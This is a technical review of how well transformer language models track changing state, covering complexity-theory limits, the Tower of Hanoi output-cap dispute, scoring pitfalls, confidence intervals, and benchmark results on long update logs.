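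A transformer passes every token of the prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time and can update each one with information from the tokens before it. The number of layers is fixed by the design, whether the prompt contains five swaps or five thousand. The model runs through the stack once for each token of its reply.

Complexity theorists describe this sort of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The *depth* of a circuit is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates at most polynomial in the input length. These circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, and threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1.

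In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that everything a transformer can compute in one pass lies within TC⁰, if its internal numbers have at most on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens. The main idea is that a layer consists largely of multiplications and long sums, which threshold circuits can do at constant depth. The number of layers is also constant, so the total depth is constant. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to numbers far more precise than any practical model uses.

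The class **NC¹** allows more depth. Its circuits use gates with two inputs, and their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. This is enough for permutation composition. A solver can pair up neighbouring swaps, replace each pair with a single reordering that has the same effect, and repeat. Each round halves the number of reorderings, so a thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. Li and colleagues note that a transformer could handle such problems if its depth grew at this rate. A real model has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough sequence will need more rounds than the model can carry out.

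Running out of rounds doesn't by itself prove that the task is impossible, since a cleverer method might need no rounds. The argument against such a method is that the word problem for S₅, the group of reorderings of five objects, is *complete* for NC¹. This means that very simple constant-depth circuits can translate any problem in NC¹ into a list of reorderings. A constant-depth method for S₅ would then solve every problem in NC¹ at constant depth, making TC⁰ and NC¹ the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that they are different. If they are, no transformer can answer the S₅ problem directly at every length.

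The same reasoning applies to other tasks. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) converts the S₅ problem into a problem of following a path through a graph, so the graph problem must be at least as hard.

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Even a weaker statement, that TC⁰ does not contain all of NEXP, was still listed as a big open problem by Chen, Tal and Wang (April 2026). NEXP is a much larger class that allows exponentially long computations. It includes the S₅ problem, so a proof that S₅ lies outside TC⁰ would also have settled that question. In November 2026, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about circuits that add and multiply. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow called the proof the year's most important result in the field so far, but said that it gives no technique for separating the traditional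 classes.

### What the limit covers

The limit applies to a single model that must be right on lists of every length. As *The Parallelism Tradeoff* notes, a transformer may still solve such problems easily when the input is small, and a model with dozens of layers has more than enough of them to compose seven swaps.

The S₅ limit also doesn't apply to the point totals in *WMIP*. Adding a list of integers is in TC⁰, so a transformer could in principle total 100 updates in one pass. The models' failures at 50 and 100 updates show that trained models fall well short of what the theory permits, so they don't confirm the S₅ limit.

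Merrill and colleagues tested the prediction more directly by training models on three groups with 60 elements each: addition modulo 60, a soluble group in which the order of operations matters, and A₅, which contains half of the permutations in S₅ and is just as hard in theory. Because the groups are the same size, a model has the same number of products to learn in each. A simple recurrent network, which updates a memory after every token, learned to compose the permutations with one layer, but transformers with a fixed number of layers did not. The transformers also had more trouble than the recurrent network on easier problems, so theory alone cannot explain the difference between the designs.

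For real models, the theoretical reach may be much smaller than TC⁰, because they store numbers with a fixed number of bits. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* works out what happens at different levels of precision:

| Precision of the transformer's numbers | State tracking it can do in one pass at any length |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of bits throughout | Write-once only, or some overwrites, depending on how it rounds |
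| Fixed, except inside the attention sums | Some overwrite tasks, but not all |
| On the order of log n bits | Nothing beyond self-updates, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |

The limit is therefore relevant beyond shuffles of five objects. Even a task made up of overwrites can be too long for a model to solve with a direct answer.

Merrill and colleagues proved that the common versions of state-space models such as Mamba are also confined to TC⁰, even though they carry a running state from one token to the next. Letting the rule that updates the state depend on the input removes the limit. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* reports that one version of Gated DeltaNet, a recent design, can express all four kinds of state tracking. A low score for direct answers on such a model would need an explanation other than the TC⁰ limit.

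### What written steps add

After a model produces a token, it adds the token to the text and runs through all its layers again. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore involves 1,000 passes, and each pass can build on what the earlier ones wrote. The longest chain of computation grows with the length of the reply, even though the number of layers is fixed.

If the model can write out each intermediate order, an S₅ task that was too deep for one pass becomes a long series of easy steps. For example, the model reads the current order, DBCAE, together with the next reordering, 12534, and writes the new order, DBAEC. There are 120 possible orders and 120 possible reorderings, so each step is one of 14,400 combinations, no matter how long the list of reorderings is.

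If writing out the state takes 20 tokens per step, however, a thousand reorderings take 20,000 tokens. The model must also find the right line of the prompt at each step, and an error in one written state carries over into the states that follow. The theory guarantees that a suitable transformer could do the task this way, but not that a trained model will copy, look up and write correctly a thousand times in a row.

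A tester who wants to know whether a model can track state at all should therefore let it write out its steps, with plenty of room. Direct answers are useful for the narrower question of how much of the computation fits into a single pass. Asking a reasoning model for a short reply is not enough to test this, because the model may work out the answer in its reasoning first. The tester has to switch the reasoning off and check that the service reports no reasoning tokens, as Hou and colleagues did.

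### When the steps do not fit: the Tower of Hanoi dispute

The *output cap* is the largest number of tokens a model may produce, including its reasoning. If the required answer is longer than the cap, the model fails no matter how well it tracks the state. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether this had happened in a widely discussed experiment.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, solved the small puzzles but did much worse at around eight disks and failed completely at ten.

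The Tower of Hanoi is normally a planning puzzle, but when Shojaee and colleagues supplied the solution method in the prompt, the models had little to do except apply it and keep track of the disks. They still failed at about the same number of disks as without the method. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on how well such models reason.

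Alex Lawsen objected in a short comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. It argued that the solutions were too long for the output caps and noted that some of the models wrote that they would stop early to save space. The scoring program treated those replies as failures of reasoning.

The length of the lists makes it possible to check this. The cap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, one complete list needs this much space:

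| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 41,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 82,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 328,000 |

The objection is right for thirteen or more disks, and we can't learn anything about the model from a score of zero there. But at ten disks, the list would have taken up only about a sixth of the cap. The comment put the maximum at seven or eight disks because it assumed that the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves, which greatly overestimates the length of a plain list.

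A later study, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, avoided the output cap by asking for the solution a few moves at a time. The model they tested still had difficulty at around eight disks. They concluded that output limits had caused only part of the original failure.

That seems the fairest reading, but a model that could have fitted 1,023 moves into its reply may still have stopped because the list was long. Stopping early is a different failure from moving the wrong disk, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish the two. Testers can avoid the problem by working out the length of a full solution before they set the cap, and by separately counting replies that hit the cap, replies that stop early and complete replies with a mistake. All of these results come from models of early to mid-2025, so they are poor evidence about what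 current models can do.

### Allowing the model to run code

Lawsen's comment included a small trial in which several models had to write a program that prints the moves for a fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing the moves themselves. They did this very accurately, in under 5,000 tokens. But the standard program is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, and a model can write it without tracking the disks' positions.

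The same thing happens whenever a model can run code during a test. For the question about Leo, it could write:

```python
leo = 15
leo += 2
leo -= 2
leo -= 3
print(leo)
```

When a model answers by writing code, the Python interpreter tracks the state. The model still has to translate each sentence into the right line of code, which can be hard when a story contains negated actions or refers to "the contents of Box 1". The test therefore mostly measures this translation, along with whether the model uses code at all.

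If the task is already written as code, as in CRUXEval, the model has almost nothing to translate. GLM 5.2 got a perfect score on CRUXEval as a coding agent, but that score doesn't show how much running code helped. Measuring this would require testing the same model on the same items with and without the interpreter. *WMIP* made this kind of comparison for written steps.

A state-tracking score may also not predict skill with tools, which is a separate ability. Hou and colleagues compared their results with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models call external functions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.45 for direct answers, 0.63 for written steps and 0.72 for single-step arithmetic. With only 18 models, the differences between direct answers and the other two could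 be due to chance, but there is no sign that tracking points without written steps predicts tool use better than simple sums do.

For very long inputs, the result also depends on whether the model receives the list in a file or only in the prompt. With a file, a short program can read and apply all 64,000 assignments in the longest StateBench problems. Otherwise, the model has to copy the assignments into its program first, and the output cap becomes the obstacle again.

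## Scoring the answers

How the question is posed, how unfinished replies are treated and how results are averaged can each change a model's score by tens of percentage points, even though the task has a single computable answer.

### One item or the whole state

Most benchmarks use *exact match*, which gives credit only if the reply equals the answer computed by the program that generated the problem. The question can cover one item or the whole state. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave ten models lists of up to 1,000 room swaps among five people and asked for everybody's final room. A reply counted as correct only if all five rooms were right.

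Partial credit would give a point for each person in the right room. Five people can occupy five rooms in 120 ways, so a random arrangement is completely right less than 1% of the time. But on average it puts one person in the right room, so a model that tracked nothing would score about 20% with partial credit. In November 2026, with reasoning on, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.5-397B got none of the five 1,000-swap lists completely right. They placed 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 people correctly on average. Partial credit would give them 24%, 16% and 12%, which might look like weak tracking but is roughly what guessing gives.

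Requiring several right answers at once doesn't always lower an average much. Hou and colleagues asked 18 models to answer directly with the final values of one, two or four items, and accepted a reply only if every value was right. Average accuracy was 28.6% for one item, 25.3% for two and 23.3% for four. If each value had an independent 28.6% chance of being right, all four would be right less than 1% of the time. The average fell so little because the models were so unequal. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 got every problem right at all three sizes, while eleven others got at most two of 20 right even with a single item.

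### Multiple choice or free answer

On StateBench, guessing scores 20% when the model chooses from five options and almost 0% when it must write out the values of up to 16 variables. Lee trained a small component to read StateBench problems in two text formats and then tested it on a third. It scored 0% on writing out the complete final state and about 20% on choosing the right option, which is no better than guessing.

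A simple correction for guessing assumes that the model solves a share k of the questions and guesses among five options on the rest, so its score is k + (1 − k)/5. A score of 60% would mean it solved half. This works only if the wrong options are equally plausible, and they may not be. A model that has tracked only one variable can also reject every option that gives that variable a different value.

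Providing answer options can also change the kind of mistake a model makes. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared free answers with multiple choice on a benchmark of changing user preferences. Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate in both formats, but 82.1% of its wrong free answers were outdated values, compared with 29.4% of its wrong choices. Free answers are the better default because they are harder to guess correctly and show what the model would say without seeing the options.

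### Accuracy per step and per task

A final answer doesn't show where a model went wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define four measures for tasks in which the model reports its state as it goes:

- **Step accuracy** is the share of samples in which the update from step i − 1 to step i is correct, whether or not the state at step i − 1 was.
- **Turn accuracy** is the same measure for a turn, meaning one exchange with the model, which may contain several steps.
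- **Task accuracy** is the share of samples with no mistake in any step up to step i.
- **Horizon length** is the first step at which task accuracy falls below a chosen threshold, usually 50%.

Suppose a model keeps a running total and makes one addition error:

| Step | Operation | Correct total | Model's total | Step correct? | Task correct so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
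| 2 | Add 7 | 12 | 13 | No | No |
| 3 | Subtract 4 | 8 | 9 | Yes | No |

The third update is right even though the total is wrong. Over a long sequence, the two kinds of accuracy can differ greatly. In one of Lee's tests, a small model read 43,687 events and an ordinary program applied them in order. The model misread only event 278, for a step accuracy of 99.998%, but the state was wrong from that event to the end, at 43,410 positions, or more than 99% of them.

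Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total in their own experiments. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned integers from −99 to 99 to 100 common five-letter words. Each turn named one or more words, and the model had to look up their values, add them to the total and report the result. The prompt contained all the necessary facts and instructions, so the models did not have to plan or recall anything from training.

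When given one word per turn and asked to answer directly, all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. The models could easily look up values or add pairs of numbers when they did either alone, but their accuracy fell when they also had to keep a running total.

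A second test put all the words into one turn and searched for the longest list that a model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. With direct answers, none of the models managed more than six words, including the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Reasoning models did far better:

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
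| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

These models date from 2025, and the figures don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The figures use an 80% threshold, so they aren't comparable with the 50% horizons that other researchers report. Because this test checks only the final total, it would miss two errors that cancel out.

### How small errors add up

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The horizon length is the number of steps at which this probability equals a threshold s, or ln(s)/ln(p).

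| Step accuracy | Success over 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,048 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 13% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 81% | 6,931 steps |

A model that makes one mistake per thousand steps will usually fail a task of 2,048 steps. To succeed half the time, a model needs a step accuracy of about 99.966%, or one mistake in roughly 3,000 steps. The difference between these two error rates would not be visible on a short test.

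Sinha and colleagues conclude from this that progress can slow on short tests while remaining fast on long ones. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a benchmark of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times longer.

The formula also implies that a 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times as long as an 80% horizon, which would put GPT-5's 50% horizon at nearly 6,800 words. Both figures depend on the assumption that errors are independent and equally likely at every step.

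### When errors are not independent

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption by editing the chat history. They replaced a model's earlier answers with correct ones or with a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the model made, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Larger models also showed this effect. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

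The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning traces didn't refer to those answers. Removing old turns from the history also helped a model without reasoning, though this works only when the latest total is all the model needs.

Self-conditioning, where a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, lowers step accuracy late in a task. It doesn't lower task accuracy, because the first mistake has already failed the task. For n steps with accuracy p each, pⁿ overestimates task accuracy if mistakes become more likely even when every earlier step is correct. The smaller models also showed this decline, and were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with no earlier mistakes.

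In other cases, pⁿ underestimates the success rate. If the benchmark scores only the final answer, an overwrite can erase an earlier mistake, and a mistake about an item that doesn't affect the answer doesn't change the score. Uneven difficulty also makes pⁿ too low. Suppose a model never errs on half the problems and has a step accuracy of 99.8% on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99.9%, for which the formula predicts 13% success over 2,048 steps. The model would actually solve 51% of the problems, nearly all of them from the easy half.

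In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fitted pⁿ to 6,000 replies from five models on three tasks with 5 to 50 steps. The models had to track a three-by-three grid as it was rotated and shifted, seven variables as they were updated, and ten agents as alliances and rivalries were added among them. The third task also requires logical inference. Each model wrote out the state after every step and then gave an answer.

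On the variables, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a fitted step accuracy of 98.7%. This predicts 52% success at 50 steps, close to the 55% that it scored. On the grid, the fit was worse:

| Steps | Predicted at 92.9% per step | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 58% |
| 10 | 48% | 25% |
| 20 | 23% | 8% |
| 50 | 3% | 10% |

The model's accuracy fell faster than the formula predicted and then levelled off. Uneven difficulty would produce this pattern, but so might chance, since each score comes from only 40 problems. Chapra and colleagues report that the formula explains over 90% of the variation in accuracy on the grid and variable tasks, but a formula that fits well overall can still be far off at a particular length. Testing the length of interest is safer than extrapolating from short tasks.

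### Right answers from wrong steps

Because the models wrote out their states, Chapra and colleagues could compare each trace with the correct one. Of the replies with a correct final answer, 14.5% had at least one wrong intermediate state. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share was 8% on the variables task (23 of 285 correct answers) and 56% on the alliances task, where the model had only about 25 correct answers in 400 attempts.

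They interpret these cases as lucky guesses. They checked 20 of the alliance cases for a different but valid line of reasoning and found none. A model might instead write one state wrongly and then continue from the right one, which would be a copying error rather than luck. Either way, a benchmark that checks only final answers would give these replies full credit. Their study included no reasoning models, so the share could be quite different today.

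Scoring the trace can mark a sound solution as wrong, because the scoring program expects the full state after each step and a model that works backward from the question never writes it. Final-answer accuracy is therefore a better main score, with trace accuracy as a supplement when the prompt explicitly asks for every state.

### What a simple rule would score

Lee's baseline for the room swaps was to answer that nobody had moved. This was completely right for one of the five 1,000-swap lists, because everyone in that list happened to end up back where they started. GPT-6.2 Sol solved four of the five lists, but only three of the four in which the final arrangement differed from the starting one.

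Copying the starting value never gives the right answer on Hou and colleagues' main items, but it scores at least 23% on a separate set that tested different wordings. In 7 of that set's 30 problems, no update involves the person the question asks about, so the starting value is still correct.

The most common answer can also be a strong baseline. Lee trained a model to read comments in software projects' issue trackers and predict the new value of a field, such as the planned release. The model was right 68.8% of the time, but a rule based only on how often each value occurred in the same projects was right 61.0% of the time without reading the comments.

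Another comparison is a *snapshot control*, a paired prompt that gives the current state outright. If a model fails it, the problem is in reading the question or giving the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 40 of Guo and colleagues' snapshots correctly, so the models' mistakes on the full histories came from working out the state. Hou and colleagues ran a similar control in which no update affected the items being asked about. Average accuracy was 38% to 52%, mostly because the output limit cut replies off. Much of the failure on the matching tracking problems may therefore have been unrelated to tracking.

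### Replies that never finish

Each of Guo and colleagues' 40 full-history questions is about a log of 2,048 operations. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 of them correctly, and nine of its other replies reached the cap of 128,000 tokens without an answer. Its accuracy is 45% (18 of 40) if the unfinished replies count as wrong and 58% (18 of 31) if they are excluded.

The first figure is the accuracy a user would get with that cap. The second isn't a reliable measure of the model's ability without the cap, though it is often read that way, because the finished replies aren't a random sample. All 31 traced the queried slot backward, while six of the nine unfinished ones had started to simulate all 16 slots from the beginning. If all nine had been right, the score would have been 27 of 40, or 68%, so the score without the cap could be anywhere from 45% to 68%.

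Lee found a clearer contrast on 30 StateBench problems with self-updates and a cap of 16,384 tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 got 17 right and hit the cap on the other 13, so the cap accounted for all of its failures. GPT-6 Sol got one right, hit the cap on two, and finished the other 27 with wrong answers. Raising its cap to 65,536 tokens and its reasoning effort to high increased its score to only four of 30.

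Chapra and colleagues treat unfinished replies as missing data when they estimate step accuracy, while Hou and colleagues keep them in the denominator. Both choices are defensible, but readers can compare scores only if they know which method each one uses.

### Finding the answer in the reply

A scoring program, or *parser*, has to pick the answer out of the text. Hou and colleagues took the last integer in each reply as the answer, and counted 950 of 1,080 replies with written steps as correct. Requiring exactly one integer would have left only 2 correct, because nearly every reply also contained intermediate totals.

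The choice of parser mattered much less on short answers. Two parsers disagreed on only seven of 3,240 replies about assignments, sets and counts. In one, the model wrote "atattic", which the looser parser accepted because it contains the right answer, "attic". Strict parsers sometimes reject right answers instead. Chapra and colleagues checked 150 borderline replies by hand and found that their parser never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 2% of the right ones.

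In some format errors, the model breaks a rule about how it may work out the answer. In the running-total experiment, Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote a whole sum, such as 39 + 51 = 90, in the space for the answer. Sinha and colleagues marked this wrong even if the total was right, because the test did not allow written steps. The same reply would deserve credit in a test that allowed them.

Guo and colleagues asked models to end each reply with a line beginning "FINAL:". In a trial run, 5 of 20 replies put "FINAL:" on the same line as the explanation, so they adjusted the parser before collecting the real answers. Adjusting it afterwards is riskier, because a tester who has seen the scores may fix only the errors that hurt a favoured model. Saving the raw replies lets others check the scoring.

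### How many problems are enough

Long problems are expensive to run, so many state-tracking scores come from a few dozen replies or fewer. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible true success rates. For k successes in n attempts, its 95% limits are

(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

| Result | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full histories | 9 of 40 | 12% to 38% |
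| Claude Opus 4.8, full histories | 18 of 40 | 31% to 60% |
| Either model, snapshots | 40 of 40 | 91% to 100% |
| A perfect score on five lists | 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |

A score of five out of five is compatible with a true failure rate of 40%. Horizon lengths are uncertain too. Sinha and colleagues used 20 to 50 samples for the large reasoning models. With 20 samples, a score of 80% has an interval of 58% to 92%, so under the pⁿ formula the true horizon could be more than twice or less than half the estimate. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 is probably real, but the gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 could easily be due to chance.

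To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs 299 successes in a row. A system with a success rate of exactly 99% would pass all 299 tests just under 5% of the time. Lee's event reader passed 299 of 299 sequences. On a fresh machine with new sequences, it passed 298, which lowered the success rate that could be shown with 95% confidence to 98.4%. Showing a 99% rate with one failure allowed takes 473 sequences. Each sequence contained more than 43,000 events, but Lee counted sequences instead of events because errors within a sequence may be related.

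More samples don't help if the task is so hard that the model fails every time. Chapra and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet would do better on the alliances task if it had to restate the whole state after every operation. It got 0 of 20 with the instruction and 0 of 20 without it, so the result can't show whether restating the state helps on problems the model has some chance of solving.

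### The best format or the average

The wording of a problem can affect the score as much as the choice of model. On one wording of Hou and colleagues' problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 of 30 because the 16-token limit cut off every reply. It scored 27 of 30 on a more casual wording. When only the numbers in the problems changed, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy varied by 40 percentage points across four sets of 15 generated problems.

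*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports each open model's best score across six formats. This biases the results upward, because the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even when the format makes no difference. For example, a model that guesses among five options on 100 problems per format will score around 20% in each format, but its best score of the six will average about 25%.

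Choosing the prompt format with the highest score and reporting that same score biases the result upward. A tester can avoid this by choosing the format on one set of problems and measuring accuracy on another. The average across formats doesn't have this bias, and the lowest score shows how much the wording can reduce accuracy.

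## How accuracy changes as sequences grow

The best models of 2026 rarely fail on a dozen updates, so researchers now test them on logs of hundreds or thousands. Accuracy usually falls as the log grows. The model may be unable to track the state over so many updates, or it may be able to but fail because it has too few tokens or does not work through the log thoroughly.

### StateBench

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports StateBench results for four models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Each model had to write out the full final state, so chance accuracy is close to zero. All four did well on write-once and overwrite problems. On self-updates and swaps, their accuracy fell as the input grew, dropping to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The longest prompts have about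 15 tokens per assignment, so this range is very roughly 700 to 4,000 assignments.

Prompt length can't fully explain the difference in accuracy, because the overwrite problems have the same length and number of variables as the harder self-update and swap problems. The answers to the harder problems depend on longer chains of earlier assignments, up to 21,300 in the longest self-update problems and 32,100 in the longest swap problems.

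An output cap might still explain part of the fall in accuracy, and the paper gives neither caps nor reasoning settings for these four models. The overwrite problems don't rule this out, because they need at most 16 lookups, one for each variable. A chain of several thousand assignments may need as many written steps, so a cap would lower accuracy on the problems the models failed. In Lee's separate run, the cap accounted for all of Claude Opus 5.5's failures but few of GPT-6 Sol's, which suggests that its effect depends on the model.

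StateBench also tested smaller models that answer directly, so a cap on written steps did not affect their results. Two 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models got about 90% of the overwrite problems right, though their accuracy fell somewhat as the sequences grew. On the swap problems, they scored at chance at every length.

The researchers also trained much smaller models from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and then tested them on longer ones. Transformers with rotary position encoding, a common way to represent each token's position, stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length on the easier levels. Transformers without position encoding failed as soon as the sequences exceeded the training length. Gated DeltaNet, which updates a running memory, handled write-once, overwrite and self-update problems up to 64,000 assignments. On swaps, its better version stayed accurate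 up to about ten times the training length. When models answer directly, the length at which accuracy drops depends heavily on the design of the network.

### Following one parcel through 2,048 handoffs

Guo and colleagues published their reasoning settings, caps and reply lengths, which makes their results easier to interpret. In their logs, 16 slots each hold an item with an identifier such as P4052. Half the logs are about warehouse parcels and half about software builds. Each line is a *handoff*, which moves the items in two, three or four slots around a cycle. For example, the cycle [S01, S03, S06, S13] moves the item in S01 to S03, the one in S03 to S06, the one in S06 to S13, and the one in S13 back to S01.

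Handoffs take effect only if they are marked both "production" and "committed", so sandbox and aborted handoffs change nothing. The prompt contains the rules, the starting arrangement and all 2,048 handoffs. The models had to name the item in one particular slot at the end, without using tools.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning setting | High | Adaptive, high effort |
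| Output cap | 128,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Longest prompt | 51,836 tokens | 67,359 tokens |
| Length of finished replies | Up to 34,918 tokens | 35,631 to 103,140 tokens |
| Correct | 9 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Finished but wrong | 31 | 13 |
| Hit the cap | 0 | 9 |
| Correct on snapshot controls | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Most handoffs don't move the item in question. If the three cycle lengths are equally common, a cycle covers three of the 16 slots on average, so about 3 in 16 of the handoffs that take effect should move it. Shorter logs from the same benchmark support this estimate. They average 485 effective operations, of which 92, or 19%, belong to the chain that leads to the answer. In one 2,048-line log that the researchers checked in detail, the item moved 210 times in the last 1,534 lines. At that rate, it would move about 280 times over the whole log.

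Tracing backward from the queried slot therefore skips most of the log. Whenever an effective cycle contains the current slot, the solver switches to the slot listed just before it. All 31 finished Opus replies describe this method. Here is how it works in the log with 210 checked moves, where the question was about S01:

| Line | Cycle | Effect on the trace | Slot to follow next |
|---|---|---|---|
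| 2048 | S14, S09 | None, S01 is not in the cycle | S01 |
| 2047 | S01, S03, S06, S13 | The item came from S13 | S13 |
| 2046 | S04, S06, S12, S10 | None, the handoff was aborted | S13 |
| 2045 | S11, S14, S04, S15 | None, S13 is not in the cycle | S13 |
| 2044 | S05, S01, S15, S12 | None, S13 is not in the cycle | S13 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 514 | S06, S11, S14, S08 | The item came from S14 | S14, but Opus stayed at S08 |

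Opus made no mistake in the first 210 moves. At line 514, it should have switched from S08 to S14 but stayed at S08. It then followed a different item's history back to S16 and answered P7085. The correct trace leads to S11 and P4052.

P7085 had been in S01 until line 2044, so the answer was an outdated value. All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had once been in the queried slot. But almost any wrong identifier would fit that description, because a slot's contents change about 280 times and there are only 16 items, so each item probably passes through every slot many times. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the model copied old values from the log.

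Reading forward takes many more tokens if the solver writes everything down. About 1,500 handoffs take effect in a log. If each slot takes six tokens, listing all 16 after every effective handoff would take 144,000 tokens, which is more than the cap. Listing only the slots that changed would take about 27,000. Most of the unfinished Opus replies had begun a full simulation, and so had Claude Sonnet 5, which hit the cap on all four pilot logs. The method was too long for the cap in these replies, so the result is little evidence of whether the model could have finished correctly.

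GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong on 31 of 40 logs, but it finished every reply with at least 93,000 tokens to spare, so the token limit does not explain its errors. It may have worked less thoroughly than Opus. The median finished Opus reply was about as long as Sol's longest, even after adjusting for Anthropic's token count, which is about 30% higher than OpenAI's for the same prompts. The published examples of Sol's answers mention only the starting slot that its trace reached, so readers cannot see where they went wrong.

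### Handoffs that wait for confirmation

In a second set of logs, Guo and colleagues made some handoffs conditional. A handoff marked "pending" takes effect only if a later line confirms it, and it then moves whatever the slots contain at that point. If a later line aborts it, or no line mentions it again, it never happens. The confirming line gives only the handoff's line number, so the solver has to look up which slots it affects.

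These logs have 1,024 lines. On average, 166 of them confirm or abort an earlier handoff, and 82 of the 485 operations that take effect do so only through a confirmation. Each log also has a control version in which the same operations take effect at the same line numbers, but every line lists its own slots.

Opus 4.8 answered correctly on 12 of 17 conditional logs, 16 of 17 controls and all 17 snapshots. None of its replies hit the cap. One of its wrong answers was to a question about slot S14. Line 876 contained a pending handoff with the cycle [S08, S09, S14, S12], and line 1007 confirmed it, moving the item in S09 to S14. Opus wrote that no effective operation had touched S14 after an earlier point, and it answered with an item that had left S14 at line 848. It had correctly dismissed another pending handoff involving S14 that no later line confirmed.

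That mistake is consistent with the idea that looking up earlier lines adds difficulty, but the overall difference could be due to chance. Five logs were answered incorrectly only in the conditional version and one only in the control, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if the versions were equally hard. The researchers had prepared 40 such logs but were able to test only the first 17. They had fixed the order in advance, so they did not pick the most striking ones.

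### LEAPS: up to 512,000 tokens

LEAPS, the October 2026 benchmark by Yen and colleagues, uses far longer inputs. It has six state-tracking tasks, four of which appear below. In the other two, the model must give the next useful command in a machine-learning project or identify a pair of code changes that are in the wrong order. The scores are averages over all 30 models in the study, at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

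| Task | State | Question | Naive answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | Three balls under five cups on each of 100 tables | Where are the balls on one table? | Random cups | 26% |
| Coins | Number of coins in 500 piles | How many coins are in three piles? | The starting numbers | 62% |
| Order book | Open buy and sell orders from ten traders | How much of a new order would trade, and at what average price? | The new order's own quantity and price | 43% |
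| Code tracking | Files in a real software project | What do 3 to 5 changed lines contain now? | The original lines, which are always wrong | 30% |

The scores are hard to compare because the tasks give credit differently. In Cups, a random guess places each ball correctly 20% of the time, so an average of 26% is barely better than guessing. In Coins, the score falls by one point for each coin of average error, so a score of 60% means the model is off by an average of 40 coins, when no pile can hold more than 100. Code tracking requires an exact match. It is probably more like overwriting than swapping, because code changes usually show the new lines in full.

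During the development of Coins, repeating the starting numbers was at first a very good answer, because each pile was equally likely to gain or lose a coin and the changes mostly cancelled out. The researchers then gave each pile its own bias towards gaining or losing coins, which makes the numbers drift further from their starting values.

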